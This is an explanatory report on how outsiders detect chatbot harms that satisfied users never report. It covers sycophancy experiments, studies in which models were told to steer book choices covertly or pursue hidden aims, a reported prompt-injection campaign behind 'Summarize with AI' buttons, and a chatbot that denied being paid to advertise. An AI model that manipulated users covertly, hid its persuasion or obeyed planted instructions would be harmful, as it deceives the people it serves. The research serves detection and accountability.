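# How journalists, auditors, whistleblowers and advocates detect chatbot harms that satisfied users never report

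## Harms that satisfied users do not report, and the outsiders who might find them

Companies that make chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini learn of many faults from users, who complain when an answer is plainly wrong or the service stops working. But a chatbot may also shift a user's belief, steer a purchase or confirm a delusion, and the user may not complain because they think the conversation went well. Someone else then has to find the harm. Journalists, academic researchers, advocacy groups and company employees have all tried, though most of them could see few private conversations and little of a model's inner workings. This report examines how well they can detect influence under those conditions.

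One experiment shows such a harm from the user's side. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people to recall a real quarrel of their own and discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, to treat whatever the participant had done as reasonable and justified for some people, and as unreasonable and unjustified for the others. People who talked to the agreeing version rated themselves about 25 percent more "in the right" than the others, and were about 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise mend things. They also liked the chatbot better. In an earlier version of the same work, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that these participants rated its answers 9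 percent higher and that their intention to use it again was 13 percent higher. Some described the agreeing version as "objective" and "fair".

Afterwards, the researchers told every participant which kind of model they had used, but ordinary users aren't told this and have no reason to ask.

The comparison model was hostile to the user's conduct, so the figures measure the difference between an adviser that agrees and one that disagrees. The difference from a neutral adviser would presumably be smaller. The quarrels were also deliberately ambiguous, so nobody can say whether any single participant really owed an apology or was harmed, and the harm can be seen only in the averages across participants.

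### Why a pleased user has nothing to report

Economists sort products by when a buyer can judge their quality. In 1970, Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which a buyer can inspect before paying, from experience goods, whose quality the buyer learns by using them. In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck and Kerschbamer give clothes as an example of a search good and wine as an example of an experience good. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, Darby and Karni (1973) added the credence good, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it.

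Car repair is the standard example. Suppose a car needs a small adjustment and the garage replaces the whole engine. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) point out in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that the customer can see that the problem is gone but cannot tell whether he got the right repair or a needlessly expensive one. If the garage had done too little, the car would still be broken and he would complain, so complaints reveal inadequate repairs but not unnecessary ones.

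Some chatbot faults are easy to notice and others are not. A crash is obvious at once, and users discover a wrong sum when the bill does not add up. No similar event exposes bad advice about a quarrel with a friend. If the friend drifts away, the user may take that as proof that the friend was the problem. *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation* (2014) lists medical and legal advice among the classic credence goods, and people now ask chatbots for both. In *Credible, Not Always Correct*, Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) studied Reddit users with legal problems and found that a minority compared answers across several models, while some put the advice to an online community before acting on it. Others acted because the answer looked like a lawyer's and reassured them. These users discuss their legal troubles in public, so the habits of people who never post remain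 unknown.

The comparison with the garage fails in two ways that matter for detection. First, a car owner may never see the old part, whereas a chatbot user can read every word of the answer but doesn't see the one the same system would have given to someone who told the story from the friend's side. Second, a dishonest mechanic knows that the engine was fine, but a chatbot's developer may not know that a given answer was bad, because personal questions usually have no correct answer to check against. Cheng and colleagues raise this difficulty for both users and developers. Giving an outsider the company's records would therefore not be enough to show which conversations went wrong.

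Economists have detected problems with credence goods without relying on complaints. Dulleck and Kerschbamer report a Swiss finding that the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. No patient had to suspect anything, because the evidence came from comparing people who could judge the service with people who could not. Outsiders often study chatbots in the same way, looking for a difference between groups that no member of either group could see.

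Satisfaction scores, the measure most readily available to companies, are a poor way to detect these harms. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of one model (GPT-5.4-mini) that differed only in their standing instructions, testing how often each kept to accurate answers while a simulated user pushed back. The version told to put accuracy first scored 81.9 percent, the default version with no special instructions 59.6 percent, and the most flattering version 8.7 percent. Human participants then rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. Their ratings of the default and most flattering versions did not differ significantly, despite the fifty-point gap in accuracy. The discussion study had 200 participants, roughly fifty per version, so it could have missed a modest difference. Even so, a company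 that watched only these ratings would have had little warning of the inaccuracy.

In the same experiment, however, people who discussed policy questions with the flattering versions changed their opinions no more often than the rest did. Agreement may mostly leave people's views unchanged, which is harmless when they were right. The result may also be partly due to the default model, which was itself rather agreeable. It sided with users' stated views 71.7 percent of the time on one benchmark, so the flattering versions had less room to differ from it.

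Some users seek out agreement. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), most participants who were free to choose picked a flattering model over more balanced ones. They chose it because the conversation was easy and they felt understood, not because of the quality of its advice. People who knowingly choose flattery are unlikely to complain about it.

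### Persuasion, manipulation and sycophancy

People who worry about chatbot influence use several words for it, and the differences affect what an outsider has to prove. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), written largely by Google DeepMind researchers, treats persuasion as influence that shapes a belief or an action and that the person could, at least in theory, resist. Coercion, by contrast, works through threats and other pressures too strong to refuse. The paper also distinguishes two kinds of persuasion. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's own decision-making. Deception, the planting of false beliefs, is a special case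 of manipulation.

Philosophers often add that a manipulator must act intentionally. El-Sayed and colleagues leave intent out and define a manipulative output by its likely effect on the reader. This helps outsiders a good deal, because they can test what a reply does, while evidence of the company's intent is usually in documents they cannot read.

El-Sayed and colleagues concede that rational persuasion is hard to separate from manipulation in practice. They give the example of a fitness coach who cites solid evidence on the benefits of exercise and also shames the client about his body. Rational persuasion can also lead to a bad outcome. Someone may follow sound advice to give a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. An auditor who checked a chatbot's replies only for false statements would pass a reply that steered the user entirely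 by what it left out.

Subtle persuasion here means influence on a person's beliefs or choices that the person does not notice at the time. It can be rational or manipulative. El-Sayed and colleagues give two reasons to expect it from chatbots in particular: long conversations allow persuasion in steps too small to notice, and no human reviews the vast majority of exchanges.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. Early tests looked for agreement with users' explicit claims of fact or opinion. Cheng and colleagues widened the idea to cover approval of the user's conduct and self-image, which a fact-check can miss. If a user writes that she thinks she did something wrong, and the model replies that she did what was right for her, it flatters her even though it contradicts her. Across 11 models, the study found that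 chatbots endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. On posts from a Reddit forum where the community had voted that the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of cases. These results measure departure from the opinions of Reddit voters and advice columnists, which reflect one set of mostly American norms. They cannot show that the models were mistaken in any particular dispute.

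Sycophancy is hard to detect because it often strengthens a view the user already held. El-Sayed and colleagues define influence to include reinforcement as well as change. But a person whose mind has not changed has nothing to notice, and a survey that asks for opinions before and after a conversation may record no movement.

### Who looks, and what they hope to find

A third party here is someone who is neither the user nor the developer. Journalists, auditors, whistleblowers and advocates do most of the third-party searching for harms that satisfied users don't report, and each group has reasons to find some harms and pass over others.

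Journalists rely on what people bring them, such as a chat history from a worried relative, a court filing or a tip from an employee. They can also open test accounts and pose as users with an invented age, history or problem. Editors want an identifiable person with a documented harm that the reporter can trace to particular conversations, so a slight drift in the opinions of a million people is hard to cover. Graver harms also make better stories, which draws reporters towards rare disasters.

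Academic auditors work mostly with numbers. They can send a model thousands of messages, run experiments on volunteers and, where a developer has released the model itself, examine its internal workings. Journals and conferences favour results that are new and statistically clear, so auditors have good reason to choose behaviours that are easy to measure. Publication is also slow, and the company may have replaced the model by the time the paper that describes it appears.

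Advocacy groups often use test accounts, as journalists do, and they also hear from their own members and supporters. They want a new law, a lawsuit or a change in company policy. Evidence that a chatbot gave dangerous advice to a tester posing as a thirteen-year-old helps them more than a finding that the product was mostly fine. This incentive is a reason to read their methods closely, but it doesn't make their transcripts false.

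Whistleblowers are current or former employees, grouped here with third parties because they give inside knowledge to outsiders. They may have seen internal experiments, usage figures, or messages in which colleagues discuss a known problem, though usually only from their own part of the company. They risk their careers and sometimes a lawsuit, and few would do so over a small statistical effect. They also have no measurement to leak if the company never measured an influence on its users.

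### What outsiders can get hold of

The kind of access an outsider has sets a ceiling on what that person can show. Five levels recur.

| Level of access | What it allows | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box access | Sending a model messages and reading its replies, and nothing more | Conversations with real users; the causes of a reply |
| Donated transcripts | Reading conversation histories that users hand over (data donation) | Everyone who does not donate |
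| Company logs | Counting a behaviour across all conversations | What users believed or did afterwards |
| Model weights and training data | Running and altering the model, examining its internal workings, looking for the source of a behaviour | Real conversations; features that the company adds around the model, such as memory |
| Internal documents | Learning what staff knew, tested and decided | Anything that nobody wrote down |

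A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, which determine its replies. For some purposes they are the deepest form of access, but a researcher who has the weights and no logs cannot tell how many people encountered a given behaviour last month. That requires logs, which also give the total number of users or conversations needed to turn a count of harmful ones into a rate. But logs record only what happens in the conversation. In the experiment on quarrels, the harm, if there was any, occurred days later and away from the screen, when somebody did not apologise.

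### From harm to published finding

For a harm to become public knowledge, five things have to happen in turn.

1. The harm leaves a trace, such as a transcript, a purchase or a change in survey answers.
2. The trace reaches an outsider. Most chat histories sit in private accounts, and a satisfied user has no motive to show them to anyone.
3. The outsider tells it apart from chance. Models can give different replies to the same message, and people change their minds for all sorts of reasons, so one bad reply followed by one bad decision proves little.
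4. The outsider attributes it to the product, and not to the user's earlier views, a news story or some other company's interference.
5. Somebody publishes it, which means getting past editors or reviewers and often past lawyers.

The chance that a given harm comes to light is the product of each step's chance of success, given that the earlier steps succeeded. If every step worked half the time, about 3 percent of harms would come to light. That might be enough for a product with millions of users if each incident had an independent chance of being reported, since a few published incidents can expose a pattern. But whatever keeps one user from noticing subtle persuasion tends to keep the others from noticing it too, so a hundred thousand unnoticed incidents can produce no more reports than one. Outsiders can bypass the first two steps by making their own traces through experiments or test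 accounts, but they then have to show that real users encounter the same behaviour.

A trace can reveal hidden manipulation and who is behind it, but only to investigators with access to it. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were planting instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Users who clicked got a summary, but the instructions also told their AI assistant to remember the company as a trusted source in future conversations. Microsoft's security researchers found 50 such prompts from 31 companies by reviewing links in email traffic over 60 days, which requires access that no journalist or academic has. The repeated wording and the existence of ready-made tools for planting the prompts ruled out coincidence. The links also showed that ordinary businesses were responsible, not the makers of the assistants.

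All of this is evidence of attempts. Microsoft says their success varied between assistants and over time. It did not measure whether anyone bought anything as a result. To illustrate the harm, it described an imaginary finance chief who commits millions to a supplier on an assistant's advice, having forgotten the button he clicked weeks before.

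## Experiments on influence that people do not notice

An experiment can show whether steering changes what people choose, which Microsoft's count of planted instructions could not. Researchers randomly assign people to a steered chatbot or an ordinary one, so a difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must come from the steering. They can then ask people what they noticed and compare the answers with the chatbot's actual instructions.

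### Steering the choice of a book

Some of the fullest measurements come from a shopping task in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). The researchers asked 2,012 regular eBook readers to choose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 popular Kindle titles. Participants believed they would receive the book they picked, but after the data were collected, logistical problems led the researchers to pay each person the price of the book instead. The software randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time.

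One group used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. The other four groups talked to a shopping assistant running on one of five models, assigned at random: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, or the Chinese models Qwen3 235b or DeepSeek v3.2. The assistant showed the first of these groups sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. The researchers instructed the second group's assistant to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. The third group got the same persuasion, but with a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label on the promoted titles. The researchers instructed the last group's assistant to persuade people and to hide that it was doing so.

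| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Reported noticing any bias | Detection accuracy | Kept the book over $1, before and after debriefing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1%, then 31.8% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3%, then 27.0% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6%, then 32.4% |
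| Chat with persuasion, warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.8%, then 33.8% |
| Chat with concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2%, then 33.0% |

To measure detection accuracy, the researchers asked each participant whether the system had seemed biased and, if so, which books it had favoured. A participant's score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and anyone who had noticed no bias scored zero.

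Replacing the search page with a chat made little difference by itself, since the gap between 22.4 and 26.8 percent could easily be due to chance. Most of the difference came from the instruction to persuade, which worked about equally well with all five models.

The column on noticing bias matters most to an outsider who depends on users' reports. Under concealed persuasion, 14.6 percent of people said they had noticed some bias, compared with 11.7 percent for the search page. The difference is not statistically significant, yet people in the concealed group chose sponsored books nearly twice as often. Someone who only counted complaints would have had no reason to investigate one product before the other. The content of the complaints was more useful. When people in the concealed group suspected bias, 68 percent of the books they named were sponsored, against 24 percent for suspicious users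 of the search page, which is close to guessing. The 68 percent is a rough figure because only 59 people in the concealed group reported any bias. Still, it suggests that someone who pooled a few specific complaints and looked for recurring product names could detect steering that the total number of complaints does not reveal.

Satisfaction scores did not reveal the persuasion either. On a five-point scale, people rated the experience of both the persuasive and neutral chats at 4.16, and the search page at 3.85. They evidently liked chatting and did not mark the assistant down for pushing books at them. A separate satisfaction measure also favoured the chats, though the gain over search was statistically clear in only two of the four chat groups. People in all groups were about equally confident that the book was a good fit.

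Salvi and colleagues then examined how the models persuaded people. In the openly persuasive chats, descriptions of sponsored books were on average 67 words longer than those of other books. The models attached caveats or discouraging remarks to unsponsored books 55 percentage points more often, and gave many of them only a flat sentence. They rarely gave sponsored books outright false praise. Participants were most likely to end up with a sponsored book when the assistant had disparaged or neglected the alternatives. Since the models chose their tactics in response to each person, this finding is a correlation and may partly reflect which people were easy to persuade. It is still a useful lead for auditors, because someone who fact-checked only the recommended book would find little wrong.

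The study involved one shopping session and books that cost at most ten dollars. The researchers ran the labelled and concealed versions a few weeks after the other three, so comparisons between the two batches are a little less reliable than comparisons within them.

### Advertisements inside ordinary answers

*GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), later published in a journal as *Ads that Talk Back* (2025), tested advertising in conversations about things other than shopping, whereas everyone in the book study had come to shop. The researchers built a website that looked like ChatGPT and ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5. Its software identified the topic of the conversation, built a profile of the user, drew a relevant product at random from a list of ten, and prompted the model to work it into the answer. The 179 participants thought they were assessing the chatbot's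 personality. They did everyday tasks, such as drafting a cover letter or making a meal plan, and then used the chatbot as they liked. Some saw no advertisements, some saw unlabelled ones, and the rest saw advertisements with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner of the reply. *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026) describes one example, in which a user who wanted a diet and exercise plan got a suggestion to use a particular calorie-counting app.

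In the groups that received advertisements, between 67 and 88 percent of people noticed products or brands in the replies, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant noticed Coursera and LinkedIn and assumed the chatbot mentioned them because they were popular and trustworthy. Others took the advertising links for references, which made the answer look better researched. People who used GPT-4o with unlabelled advertisements rated it as more credible and more helpful than people who used it without advertisements. About half of those whose advertisements were labelled said they had not noticed the label, and only three or four people clicked on it.

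These answers show why "did you notice?" is a hard question to ask well. People saw the product clearly but did not see why it was there. Asked about the same conversations, they would have shown high awareness in a survey about brand names and much less in one about advertising.

Some participants noticed the advertising, several of them by comparing the chatbot with others. One thought the advertising was fairly obvious because most chatbots don't behave that way. Nearly everyone in the study had used ChatGPT before, and Tang and colleagues warn that advertisements would be harder to spot if mainstream chatbots carried them too. Asking the chatbot was not a reliable way to check. One suspicious participant reported asking whether someone was paying it to advertise and being told no.

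The ratings are imprecise because each combination of model and advertising had about thirty people. Conversations averaged nearly eight product mentions, more than a careful company would choose, and no one bought anything. Tang and Shin write that many participants said the chatbot had influenced them, and that some had "outsourced" their decisions to it. But people can report only the influence they notice, so these statements are weak evidence about influence they miss. Salvi and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the choices of two groups.

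### Hidden aims in personal advice

Researchers who study shopping can count purchases, but those who study advice about work or friendship can measure only people's opinions. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) asked 1,035 participants from the United States and Britain to each pick a practical question about a subject such as money, health, careers, privacy or relationships. Participants rated their belief in a related statement from 0 to 100, exchanged five to ten rounds of messages with GPT-4o, and then rated their belief again.

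The researchers gave some participants a model with a hidden aim that served the model's owner at the user's expense, such as getting the user to depend on it, work longer hours, disclose personal details, spend money or adopt a particular outlook. Others talked to a model with a benign hidden aim, such as encouraging rest or pointing out cheaper options. A third group talked to a model with no hidden aim.

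Chatbots given harmful aims moved participants' beliefs about 10 points in the intended direction, while those given benign aims hardly moved them. Shen and colleagues suggest that many people may have already agreed with the benign statements and had little room to move, so the difference does not show that chatbots are naturally better at promoting bad causes. Giving the model a profile of the user's personality and values did not measurably increase the effect. The main results measure beliefs, so they show that undisclosed instructions work but not how many participants detected them.

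Shen and colleagues also tested whether anyone could have detected the changes in belief by reading the conversations. Existing methods for spotting manipulative language did not track these changes well. The researchers then gave four models the transcript, the statement and the person's starting belief, and asked them to predict the final rating. The best predictions, from GPT-4o, had a correlation of 0.46 with the real changes, accounting for about a fifth of the variation between people. The typical error was 20 points, almost as large as the spread of the changes themselves, which was about 22. Such predictions are of some use across a thousand conversations, but of very little use to a reporter who has one chat history and wants to know whether it changed the owner's mind. The reporter would also rarely know the person's starting belief.

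Even a chatbot with no sponsor or hidden aim can influence people who ask it for personal advice, as the agreeing chatbot did in the quarrel experiment described earlier. In a companion experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 804 people read a dilemma and a chatbot's reply, and imagined themselves as the person who had asked. Reddit voters had judged that person to be in the wrong. Readers of an agreeing reply rated themselves 62 percent more in the right than readers of a disagreeing one, and were 28 percent less willing to make amends. Both effects were over twice as large as in the earlier experiment's live conversations, perhaps because people hold firmer views about their own quarrels than about a stranger's.

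In both experiments, people also placed more trust in the model that agreed with them. This makes harm harder to detect, because a user who trusts an adviser has less reason to check its advice elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues found a likely reason why people were less willing to apologise. The agreeing model's replies mentioned the other person less often and were less likely to raise that person's point of view.

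### Suggested sentences and delayed goodbyes

Writing assistants influence people less obviously, because they offer to finish the user's sentence and don't appear to be giving advice. In an early experiment on this, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, whose suggestions favoured one answer. Their posts leaned towards that answer, and so did their opinions in a survey afterwards. Many were unaware that the suggestions were slanted.

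Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues tested whether people's attitudes shifted simply because they picked up arguments they had not considered. Their follow-up paper, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, reports two further experiments with 2,582 people. Writing with the biased assistant moved attitudes more than reading similar suggestions as plain text, so new information cannot fully explain the shift. Most participants again did not notice the bias or its effect on them. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not remove the effect.

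Outsiders have particular difficulty detecting this influence because a finished post doesn't show which phrases began as suggestions, and the writer will defend it as her own. The evidence is in the record of the suggestions, which she probably never saved.

Companion apps, which offer a simulated friend or partner, can influence people more openly. De Freitas and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined 1,200 farewells across six popular apps. In more than a third of them, the companion used an emotional tactic to delay the user, such as making them feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something they were about to miss. The researchers then tried the same tactics on 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. Some tactics increased activity after the goodbye by as much as 14 times. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained the extra engagement.

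People who get angry have usually noticed something, and participants did rate these farewells as manipulative. This is therefore only partly a case of subtle persuasion, because users may see the tactic without realising how much longer it keeps them talking. It is also comparatively easy for an outsider to find, since it appears in a visible message at a predictable moment, which a researcher can trigger by typing "goodbye".

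### Open and concealed persuasion

Researchers have measured the effect of persuasion most thoroughly in politics, where the persuasion is usually obvious. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, ran three experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. People gave their opinion before and after talking with a model that argued for one side. Special training made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27 percent more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual had less effect. The changes that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. The researchers estimated that a model combining the most effective methods would move opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale.

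That figure is not a good estimate of covert influence, because a participant whose chatbot argues steadily for one policy can see what it is doing and discount it. Comparing the 16 points with the 10 that Shen and colleagues found for hidden aims also doesn't show that open argument has more influence. The two studies used different questions, models and participants, and opinions on a tax policy may be easier or harder to change than beliefs about one's working hours.

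The book experiment allows a better comparison because the task stayed the same while the openness of the promotion varied. Telling people about the promotion reduced the choice of sponsored books by 5.7 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. Instructing the model to hide its intent reduced it by 20.5 points. People choosing at random would pick sponsored books 20 percent of the time, and the concealed promotion kept about half of the increase above that level. To stay inconspicuous, the models gave up some of their most effective tactics, especially the perfunctory treatment of rival books.

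A company that tells its model to be discreet because it fears exposure will probably persuade fewer people, so the prospect of an audit may limit covert influence even when the audit would not detect it. Labels appear to be less effective. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people understood the word "Sponsored" as a fact about the book but did not use it to reinterpret what the assistant was telling them.

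### Choices that people keep after learning of the steering

A defender of commercial steering could reply that nobody in the book study lost anything. Most people who had kept their book still kept it after the researchers revealed which titles were sponsored and what the study was about. They had also been as sure as everyone else that the book suited them. It is hard to identify a harm when someone stands by a choice after learning how it came about.

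The defender may be largely right about these books. The titles came from readers' lists of the best books of the decade, and sponsorship was random, so people were steered to books that were on average as good as the others.

But keeping the book is a weak test of whether steering did harm. The researchers offered a choice between the book and one dollar, and more than three-fifths of the people in the main persuasion group took the dollar before they knew about the sponsorship. Those who kept the book showed only that it was worth more than a dollar to them. The researchers did not offer them the book they would have chosen with a neutral assistant. Similarly, the garage customer from the previous section lost the difference between the price of a new engine and the price of a small adjustment, but he would still keep the engine after learning that the adjustment would have been enough,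 because he has already paid for it.

The debriefing also does not return a person to the position she was in before. She now knows that the assistant favoured one book, but she has still heard its doubts about the others and not what might have made her want them.

The averages also hide some people for whom the defence fails by its own standard. In the main persuasion group, about 152 people first kept their book, and 26 of them (roughly one in six) exchanged it for the dollar after the debriefing. In the search group, 10 out of about 133 did. A few people in each group switched the other way. Nearly two-fifths of the persuasion group had never chosen a sponsored book, so the rate of regret may have been higher among people whom the assistant had actually steered.

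The defence is weakest when the influence has changed the belief that a person would use to judge it. For example, a chatbot with a hidden aim might persuade someone that long working hours are a sign of character. If she later learns of the aim and says she is glad of the advice, her approval may come from that same conversation. The influence may also harm other people, such as the friend who never receives an apology, and the user's continued satisfaction with the chatbot does not help them.

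Some philosophers would reject the defence altogether. Shen and colleagues draw on work by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, who regard manipulation as an infringement of a person's autonomy, whether or not it leaves her worse off. An outsider who takes this view has to document how the influence worked. An outsider who wants to show a loss needs a case where one option is clearly worse. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026) gives the example of a sponsored product that costs more than an otherwise equal rival. The buyer's loss is then the difference in price, even if she is pleased with the purchase.

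### Models that researchers instructed to persuade

In most of these experiments, the researchers gave the model its aim. The results therefore show what current chatbots can do when someone deliberately uses them to influence people, and how few people would notice. They are not evidence that ChatGPT or Gemini is secretly steering anyone. Tang and Shin note that OpenAI, which is introducing advertisements in ChatGPT, has said it will not let the ads alter the chatbot's replies.

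The chatbots in the comparison groups were the most like ordinary ones in these studies, and their results are somewhat reassuring. Without an instruction to persuade, the shopping assistants described sponsored and unsponsored books in nearly identical language. When Shen and colleagues gave GPT-4o no hidden aim, participants' beliefs did not change in one group and moved about 3 points in the other. That shift was statistically significant on one test but not on another. Both studies tested only a handful of models, in single sessions rather than over months of use.

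Two of the studies come closer to products that people use. De Freitas and colleagues found the farewell tactics they studied in apps already on the market. Cheng and colleagues instructed their model to agree, but they checked that it endorsed people's conduct about as often as leading commercial models do.

Both behaviours are visible in the replies, so anyone with an account can look for them. A secret commercial arrangement would be harder to find, because it would be in standing instructions that only the company can read. Salvi and colleagues could measure their assistants' favouritism because they had the list of sponsored books. Without such a list, an outsider studying a real shopping assistant would have to infer which products are sponsored from which ones get longer and warmer descriptions.

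## Why small shifts in opinion leave no case to report

In the experiments above, researchers chose who talked to a steered chatbot, so they had another group to compare with those people. Once a company releases its chatbot to everyone, outsiders have no such group. The chatbot may then change many people's opinions, yet a reporter could not present any one of them as an example.

Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot, and half of them would support a higher fuel tax if they had never used it. The chatbot's answers lean slightly towards the tax, and support among users rises to 52 percent. Some experiments have produced larger shifts, but this one adds two million supporters, which could decide a close referendum.

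Nobody can name any of the two million people the chatbot persuaded, because people change their minds about taxes all the time. Suppose that without the chatbot, five million users would have come to support the tax that year and another five million would have turned against it. With the chatbot, seven million come to support it. A reporter who picks one of the seven million at random has a five in seven chance of picking someone who would have changed her mind anyway. If her chat history contains a persuasive answer from the week before, it is more likely that the chatbot changed her mind, but nobody can observe what she would have thought without it.

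There may be no particular two million people to find, because the chatbot might have won over three million and turned one million against the tax, or made every user slightly more likely to support it.

### How many people a survey would need

A survey could detect the shift without identifying anyone. Statisticians use this formula to estimate how many people it would need:

n per group ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

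Here p₁ and p₂ are the expected shares of supporters in the two groups, and n is the number of people to survey in each. The 7.85 comes from two conventions. Researchers usually accept a 5 percent risk of reporting a difference, in either direction, when none exists. They also want an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. *Statistical primer* gives the corresponding values from the normal distribution as 1.960 and 0.842, and the square of their sum is 7.85.

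Large differences can be detected with few samples. In *Quality of Essential Medicines from Different Sources in Enugu and Anambra, Nigeria*, researchers used the formula to plan a comparison of medicines from licensed and unlicensed sellers. They expected 12.3 percent of one group and 28.2 percent of the other to fail laboratory tests, so they needed 97 samples of each.

Detecting a two-point shift in support for the fuel tax would take a survey of about 9,800 people per group. Detecting a one-point shift would take about 39,200 per group, because halving the difference quadruples the number required. The survey would have to be almost as large for a chatbot with one million users as for one with 100 million. A poll of 1,000 people per group would reliably detect only gaps of about six points or more.

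These figures assume that the investigator already suspects that the chatbot shifts opinion on the fuel tax. Someone who tests twenty policies at the 5 percent level should expect one false alarm even if the chatbot influences nobody. Testing at the 1 percent level would reduce that risk but require about 14,600 people per group, based on the sample-size constant of 11.68 given in *The experimental design of postmortem studies*.

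### Finding people to compare

The survey also needs a comparison group that never used the product, but people who avoid chatbots differ from users in other ways. They may be older or more wary of technology, and they may have disagreed with users about fuel taxes before chatbots existed. Any of these differences could produce a two-point gap. A larger sample would measure the gap more precisely but wouldn't show whether the chatbot caused it.

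As a chatbot spreads, the people who have never used it become fewer and less typical. It may also influence them indirectly, through friends who use it and articles written with it. If it does, the difference between users and non-users understates its effect.

Random assignment would solve most of this problem. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) showed some participants a video unrelated to politics while others talked to a persuasive chatbot. People who have used a chatbot for years cannot serve as an unexposed comparison group, but researchers can pay some of them to stop using it.

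Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 active ChatGPT users who were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. They randomly assigned 306 to stop for fourteen days and 319 to stop for one day, and blocked more than thirty assistants on the participants' browsers. The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group and saw more people in person.

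The same design could measure opinions, but it would need many more participants. A single survey of about 310 people per group would reliably detect only gaps of about 11 points or more. Zhao and colleagues also questioned participants before the break, which makes a study more sensitive. Even so, if people's answers before and after correlated at 0.8, detecting a two-point shift would take about 3,500 people per group. Paying one group $80 each to stop for two weeks would cost about $280,000.

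Even if people's opinions stayed the same after two weeks without the chatbot, it could still have influenced them, because someone it persuaded last year will probably still hold that opinion. If opinions on fuel tax did change, the cause might be the influence of friends, with whom people spent extra time.

### Bans, outages and staggered releases

Sometimes an event cuts some people off from a product for reasons unrelated to their opinions. Researchers call this a natural experiment, and it can give them a comparison group they could not have created themselves.

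Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in the spring of 2023 over privacy concerns. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared programmers in Italy with programmers in Austria and France, using public records from the code-sharing site GitHub. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the likelihood of releasing a finished piece of software fell by about half in the first two business days after the block, then recovered. Total activity and the output of programmers who listed no organisation did not measurably change.

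The recovery shows why a ban is a poor test of slow influence. Searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose in Italy after the ban. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) interprets the pattern as people looking for a way back to ChatGPT and soon finding one. Kreitmeir and Raschky think the brief drop in output probably reflects the time programmers spent getting around the ban.

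*Beyond Code* (2025) points out that people who evade a ban also make its effect look smaller, because researchers count them as cut off when they are not. If half of Italy's users had evaded the block, a two-point effect on opinion would have appeared as one point, and the survey would have needed four times as many people to detect it.

GitHub automatically records the time of every action, so the economists could look back at the weeks before the ban. Opinion researchers would have had no such record of views on fuel tax. They would have needed to ask the right question in Italy and a neighbouring country before a ban that few people expected, and again afterwards. Comparing the change in each country, with new respondents each time, would take about 19,600 people in each of the four surveys.

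Outages are more common than bans but usually last hours. That may disrupt someone's work, but it is hardly long enough to undo a belief formed over months.

Staggered releases are more promising because they let researchers study people as they start to use a product. If a company launches a chatbot in one country six months before another, researchers can survey both countries before the first launch and again before the second. But companies choose the order for commercial and legal reasons, and opinion in the two countries may have been diverging already. A company that gives a new version to a random tenth of its users creates a far better experiment, but outsiders usually can't analyze it because only the company knows who received the new version.

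### Testing the answers instead of the users

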